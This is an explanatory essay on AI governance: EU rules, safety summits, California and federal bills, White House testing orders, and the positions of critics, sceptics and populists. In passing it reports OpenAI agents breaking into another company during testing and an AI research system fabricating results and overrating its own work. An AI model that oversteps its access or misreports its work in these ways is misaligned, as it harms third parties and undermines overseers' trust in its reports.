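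European officials wanted to protect people's safety and rights, and to have one set of rules instead of 27. They also hoped to set a standard for the rest of the world, since a company that wants European customers must comply wherever it is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay, including Mistral and others that Europe most wanted to see catch up. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

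### Summits, treaties and China

A national law does little to reassure a government that fears losing to a less careful rival. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 partly for that reason. There, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the joint declaration, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the future.

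*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that international meetings have since turned to sovereignty, investment and adoption. CSIS also sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, which several American states now require. The summits may therefore have influenced later laws more than relations between countries.

China has its own plan for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The government says it wants AI to stay under human control and benefit developing countries, a message that appeals to governments with few chips of their own. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more say over technical standards and a place to argue against American export controls.

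The United States and China began talking more directly about AI in autumn 2026. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) recounts that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to be "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

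An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other, because one could tell the other that a runaway AI system was not a deliberate attack. The channel would not limit what either country builds, but a draft treaty published by MIRI's researchers in November 2025 would. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for Europe's extra duties, and moved most advanced chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms would let developers do more each year within the same cap. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which governments would have to police along with hardware.

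### California's two attempts

The most important American legislation began in the states. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047, a bill to regulate models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm.

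Hinton and Bengio supported the bill because they feared a catastrophe. Musk supported it even though it would have covered his AI company. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that the federal government should make such rules. Andreessen Horowitz objected to making developers liable for what other people did with their models, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that the bill would harm open models and university research.

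Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Supporters could answer that a law covering the most likely source of a catastrophe is better than none, and that legislators could add other models later.

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and to protect employees who raise alarms. Fines reach $1 million per violation. The new law does not ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect Washington to act in time. OpenAI asked California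 to accept compliance with Europe's code or a federal testing agreement instead. Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the state was regulating how companies develop AI rather than how people use it.

### The fight over preemption

Companies that could not stop state laws could still ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he wanted federal rules to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and quotes Amodei calling the ten-year ban "too blunt". Republican governors defended their states' powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. She negotiated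 a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it.

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban exaggerates the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, but Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round* described the second attempt as no better than the first. Congress passed a defence law in December with provisions on military AI, while Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes partisan disagreement over preemption in broader bills on children's safety. The same month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones.

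In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws in exchange for federal duties. Their draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour, including the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the preemption.

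Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. When the sponsors narrowed that clause in July, he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The sponsors had also strengthened the auditing and reporting rules, so the narrower preemption may explain only part of his change of mind.

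*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for giving AI companies a duty of care and letting Washington block unsafe models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft Anthropic had circulated was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model.

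### The White House moves towards testing

The Trump administration changed its policy without asking Congress for a law. Bullock traces the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Until then, officials had largely dismissed the national security risks of AI. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

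In August a group of Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how the assessments worked and what its policy was on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation in mid-September. Two weeks later the White House published another order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

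Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), its members include Vance and Bessent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

An informal system can adapt within days, while a law may take years to amend. But the next president can drop the informal system as easily as Trump set it up, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials treat every company alike. A company that needs the administration's goodwill to release a model also has a reason to stay friendly with the president, whatever the test results are.

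### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is the oldest. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safety continuously.

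If the verifiers found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. A company could challenge the order in court. Defying it would cost up to $10 million a day per violation.

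The bill's standard for acceptable risk leaves much to judgement, because verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An accelerationist who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept considerable risk under that standard, while Yudkowsky would accept almost none. The developer would choose and pay the verifiers, much as companies do with their financial auditors, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

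*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' varied reasons for backing the bill. Obernolte wanted clear rules that would keep America in the lead, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked the exemption for start-ups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire", and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news of the OpenAI break-ins.

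Endorsements in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* are equally mixed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill's light touch, while Nathan Calvin of the youth-led group Encode saw it as a meaningful improvement that left important issues unresolved. Some supporters have a stake in the details. For example, Andrew Freedman, who praised the plan for a competitive market in verification, runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such a market. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

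Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version leaves stronger state laws in force and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. He had presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's benefits, so he may have held back because the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act goes further than FRONTIER by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, though independent organisations would still do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says people in the industry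 had warned him for years of an existential threat, and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. The most obvious obstacle to a licensing law is the administration's stated preference for cooperation.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or how much computing power and other resources go into a model, and could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues, who consider the bill the strongest of the three, say the oversight requirement would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

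*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had hacked other companies. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy wanted clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

SAFE would remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology had already argued that government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones because there are only about five leading companies. But government assessments would depend on an agency that has recently lost senior staff. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Most of SAFE's duties would start 18 months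 after the bill became law, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. That is well after the 6-to-12-month period in Amodei's warning about rogue agents.

### Where each group stands

Export controls have divided Congress and the companies differently than safety rules have. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Banks stressed competition with China, and Warren did not want small businesses and universities to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Microsoft, which buys the chips, supported the bill, but Nvidia, which sells them, opposed it. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence law.

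The table names the person or organisation whose statement fills each cell, because members of the same group often disagree. Several of those statements come from outside the federal bills. In their 2024 paper on extreme risks, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development, and to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored bills to require testing before release, make developers liable for defective AI products and cut AI trade with China. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both licences and export controls, because they think attempts to keep AI from spreading will fail and leave society less resilient. The AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, testified against the ten-year ban on state laws. OpenAI accepted liability for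 severe harms in its blueprint, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it did so in a single principle without a workable standard.

"Not found" marks a missing statement, which does not mean that the group is neutral.

| Group | Approval before release | Developer liability | Preemption of state laws | Power to slow development | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-focused commentators | Future of Life Institute: no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Future of Life Institute: for | Alliance for Secure AI: against the three-year version | MIRI: for a worldwide halt | Yudkowsky: track every advanced chip sold |
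| Developers | OpenAI: for in 2023, against in 2025, for a testing requirement in 2026; Anthropic: for tests that can block a release | OpenAI: for, in principle | OpenAI and Google: for; Anthropic: against a ban without national rules | Anthropic: for a speed limit, against a pause | Anthropic: for; Microsoft and Google: against limits on friendly countries |
| Technical researchers | Hinton and Bengio: for, above a high level of capability; LeCun: against regulating research | Hinton and Bengio: for | Not found | Hinton and Bengio: for | Not found |
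| Institution builders | Schiff: for | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer: for | Obernolte: for; Jacobs: against | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer: for | Banks and Warren: for |
| Critics of present harms | Not found | Not found | AI Now Institute: against | Not found | Not found |
| Accelerationists | Andreessen: against | Andreessen Horowitz: against, for other people's misuse | Andreessen Horowitz: for | Andreessen: against | Not found |
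| Sceptics | Narayanan and Kapoor: against licences | Not found | Not found | Not found | Narayanan and Kapoor: against |
| Populist opponents | Hawley: for compulsory testing | Hawley: for | Bannon and Sanders: against | Bannon: for a ban on superintelligence | Hawley: for |

Developers have changed their positions on approval before release more than any other group has. Companies and their investors are most clearly at odds with everyone else over preemption, though Obernolte and, at times, Anthropic are exceptions.

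### Why opponents vote together

Bannon and Warren both opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Bannon thought technology companies would use the time to do as they liked at workers' expense, and Warren has spent much of her career trying to limit corporate power. They would disagree about many of the laws a state might pass, but the ban threatened state laws on deepfakes, hiring software, children's chatbots and catastrophic risk, so anyone who valued one of them had a reason to oppose it.

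Agreement of this kind is easier to reach when the aim is to block something. Ninety-nine senators rejected preemption without having to agree on what should replace it. Seventeen months later, Congress had not passed any of the three bills on advanced AI. The supporters of each bill have to agree on who tests a model, who pays and what happens if it fails.

Some alliances have nevertheless formed around specific rules. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July, has one sponsor from each party (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or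 shut them down. Legislators can support that requirement whether they fear extinction, hackers or a power grid failure.

Such alliances can break when a bill's scope expands. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles much AI legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles meant to address catastrophic risks "and other AI harms". Covering those other harms could win over critics who have had little reason to support laws about extinction. It could also drive away Republicans such as Franklin, who backed the FRONTIER Act because it applied to only a handful of companies.

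## What critics of present harms, sceptics and populist opponents ask for

The "other AI harms" that Cantwell wants Congress to cover are among the oldest subjects in AI regulation. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, almost five years before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and critics of present harms had supplied much of the evidence for such bans. Sceptics and populist opponents organised later. All three groups distrust AI companies' promises, but critics of present harms want to stop harmful uses, sceptics want society to adapt, and populists want more say over who controls the technology.

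### How the critics' field began

The field grew out of research on fairness in the mid-2010s. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. They checked its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk.

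The program's maker replied that a given score was about equally reliable for both races. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and that 60% of the people the program flags in each group go on to reoffend. If it flags 60 people in the first group, it is wrong about 24 of them, which is almost half of the 50 who do not reoffend. If it flags 20 in the second group, it is wrong about 8, which is a tenth of the 80 who do not reoffend. When the groups' rates differ, an imperfect program cannot be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness to give up, and critics do not want a vendor to decide that in private.

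In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released better versions within months. In a follow-up test, Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that publishing a named company's failures can make it fix them.

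Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017 to study AI's effects on society. The conference now called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency, first met the following year. Justen also credits Gebru and Margaret Mitchell with helping create model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different people. Developers now use them widely but usually fill them in themselves.

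Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. In late 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company ended her employment at once, calling it a resignation. It dismissed Mitchell two months later. Many critics concluded that companies would not tolerate research that threatened their main products. In 2021 Gebru founded an independent institute, DAIR, with money from foundations.

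### The distraction argument

Critics argue that talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Legislators can hold only so many hearings, foundations have limited budgets, and few people know enough about AI to investigate it. They say work on a future superintelligence therefore leaves less time for dealing with software that wrongly denies people jobs or welfare payments.

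They also think such talk serves the companies. It moves the discussion from what a company has done to what its product might do one day, so an executive can support rules for future models while the company goes on using other people's work without permission. They object, too, that it blames the AI itself. When Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major answered the pause letter in March 2023, they insisted that the harms come from the people and companies that deploy these systems.

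Wang (2024) adds in *Contesting AI Safety* that because warnings of extinction concern all of humanity, it is easy to forget to ask whose safety is at stake. He quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, on a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Wang also thinks fear of China winning an AI race turns trade policy into safety policy, even though the rivalry itself may increase the danger.

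Commentators focused on catastrophe reply that a danger is no smaller because somebody profits from mentioning it, and that concern about one harm need not reduce concern about another. By the time Justen wrote, Open Philanthropy had directed more than $530 million to work on the risks of advanced AI. If it had not been interested in those risks, it would probably have spent most of the money on its other causes, such as global health, rather than on audits of hiring software. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

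These replies are less convincing about legislation, where the choice of harm determines what a law requires. Wang compares SB 1047 with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document that critics had influenced. A model could satisfy the California bill and still discriminate, or satisfy the Blueprint and help cause a disaster. But pursuing one kind of law does not necessarily prevent the other. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. Legislators postponed Colorado's law after businesses objected, so the main obstacle there was industry opposition rather than a preoccupation with extinction.

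### What the critics want

Critics want independent experts to audit AI systems in the places that use them, such as hospitals, courts and personnel departments, and to report how well the systems work for different groups. The Blueprint also called for limits on the data a system may use. Bender and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. Some critics would ban certain uses, because a facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for mass surveillance.

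Their labour demands cover the people who make AI as well as those it may replace. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. A few months earlier, Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru had argued that such workers needed help to organise across borders. Wang wants stronger employment rights for people whose work AI automates.

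The AI Now Institute regards most of these harms as results of corporate power. A few companies own the data centres, the data and the most capable models, so customers and regulators depend on them for the technology and for information about it. In 2023 the institute and two other groups proposed that governments immediately enforce existing laws against AI companies, set clear prohibitions and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. Such rules would make critics' own expertise more valuable, because AI systems would have to be audited. Gebru's case suggests that this benefit is a poor explanation of critics' motives, because she could have kept a well-paid job by withdrawing a paper.

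### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor became known for exposing AI products that did not work, the subject of their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In April 2025 they set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expected AI to keep improving but thought its largest economic effects would take decades. They are sceptics only in this sense. "We're not AI skeptics," said Narayanan (2026) in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they chose the word "normal" to counter the idea that AI is an exception to the history of technology.

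Their argument depends on a distinction between inventing a method and the work of turning it into products and getting people to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. Large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

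Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned within a few hours to play better than any person by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers could not risk crashing thousands of them to speed up the learning. Progress can also be slow where organisations have knowledge that nobody has written down, or data they do not want to share. Test scores can hide these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law and reveals little about whether a model could prepare a client's case.

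One objection is that software spreads faster than electric motors. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers within three years of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, and that asking a chatbot an occasional question is different from reorganising a business around it. Hours of use would therefore test their theory better than numbers of users.

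They also reject the usual picture of superintelligence. In their view, people are powerful because of their tools, and AI is another tool. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The first prediction rests on their belief that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. It would still hold if AI only matched the best human forecasters, but a large and lasting lead would refute it.

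### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on preparing society to withstand accidents and attacks, which they call resilience. They oppose relying mainly on non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They also fear that licences would concentrate AI in fewer companies and worsen inequality.

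They disagree with catastrophe-focused commentators partly about evidence. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that more research could find out. They do not think a government should restrict people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that experts cannot base on past cases or a reliable model. Yudkowsky would answer that if governments wait for a past case of human extinction, it will be too late to act.

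The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government powers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argued that governments could limit nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Advocates of a halt think advanced chips are such a bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan now call chip export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but they expect the controls to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by months at most, because models anyone can download are not far behind the best ones.

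They would use that time to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, to pay people who find software flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that a criminal can use a new AI ability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Slow diffusion may therefore protect jobs but not prevent attacks. They also admit that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, which the US government has struggled to provide.

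### Agreements and disagreements with "AI 2027"

In the same month that *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, said in a reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expected a loop of AI self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

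In November 2025 both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that match the best people at virtually everything while working faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Both wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and government experts who can follow AI progress. They opposed letting current AI control critical systems and thought a company should not be able to hide a rapid acceleration in AI research from the public.

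| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly limits AI's effects? | Learning from the real world, and slow change in organisations | AI's own abilities, until it automates AI research |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon, and not through laboratory work alone | Median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively |
| Will people still do some jobs better? | Yes, many jobs for at least 50 years | Hardly any once strong AGI arrives |
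| How important is alignment? | Helpful, as one defence among several | Essential, because other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI |

### How the sceptics answered the progress of 2026

Both sides, including "AI 2027", had also forecast that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. The 2026 AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Buterin cited as a sign of how fast AI has advanced, counts heavily against that forecast unless one excludes mathematics from science. It is therefore evidence that both sides underestimated progress.

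The sceptics' main answer is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results, but see a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. Kapoor's team had tested this on AI research itself, as reported in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications, but it settled on ideas too early, overrated its own work and left much of its time unused. The original papers' authors graded its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

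Two papers are a small sample, and a researcher may prefer their own approach. But another team, Owen and Bye (2026), reached a similar result with a more objective measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they asked recent models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

Xuan (2026), in *REE*, reports much better results on 100 research problems from 23 fields. AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution, and a score measured their progress against an expert's. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. This is compatible with the sceptics' distinction because every task came with a score. But many scientists spend much of their time improving measurable results, so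 AI could change research a great deal before it can choose good questions. The agents were also newer than the system in Kapoor's test, which his team plans to repeat as models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with more. In the July break-ins, OpenAI's agents did misbehave during testing, but the test itself harmed another company. Hugging Face, however, contained the intrusion with its own defences, as advocates of resilience would hope.

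The claim about slow economic change has held up better. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could point to unemployment below 5% and about average growth. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the historical pattern, and the two have acknowledged that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. This condition makes the theory harder to refute with laboratory advances, but they have also committed to measuring the development most likely to refute it. In November, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit, STABL, to study self-improvement, the spread of AI and what slows it.

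They want to help AI spread, which separates them from many critics of present harms. Kapoor and colleagues complain about people who defend existing professions and institutions for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Watters rejected their framing in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a series on AI in education. Narayanan has taken the argument to a wider audience, including in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

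### Who the populist opponents are

Trade unions were among the first to win enforceable limits on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters got a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI or treating a program as a writer. Unions do not necessarily want less AI. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers to use AI. According to Gage, the same union now helps fund the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates close to the industry. Both decisions make sense if the union mainly wants teachers to have a say in how schools use AI.

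Religious leaders talk more about human dignity. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution and AI was bringing another. That month the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump to support AI that cures diseases and oppose autonomous machines that are smarter than people and beyond anyone's control. Religious groups have since joined unions in backing the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that some religious groups plan to mobilise their congregations, which could bring many people who never read about AI policy into the debate.

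On the right, Bannon opposes AI on economic, political and religious grounds (Fortune, 2025). He warned that it could "crush the working class" and called the government's support for the industry "corporatism and crony capitalism" (AlterNet, *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*). Justen writes that Trump's populist base also fears for children's safety and for family and religious values.

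The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Humans First, which Kremer chairs, as conservative and anti-AI. The group wants an "America First AI policy" and announced a day of protest against data centres for 18 July, with rallies in at least 13 places across five states (Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). Kremer has said of the technology executives allied with Trump, "All they care about is power and control and money" (Raw Story, *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*).

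On the left, Democratic donors and technology workers also fund populist groups. Gage says their aim is to make accepting the AI industry's money hurt candidates more than it helps them. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead one of the groups, Tomorrow Together. Another, Who Decides, organises people but does not spend money on candidates.

Local opponents of data centres are the least tied to a party. Sanders and Schneier found progressives and Trump voters protesting together in states including Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan. Chow and Booth (2026) report in *The People vs. AI* that nearly 200 activists from both parties met in Virginia to discuss the environmental and social effects of data centres, which they blamed on corporate greed. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count of 75 projects,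 worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, though some may still go ahead. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

### Who controls AI and who pays for it

Populists of both parties object that a few companies make decisions about AI while everyone else bears the burden. A resident may see a data centre use local land, water and power for a product that could later take their job. The data centre itself employs few people once the many construction jobs end.

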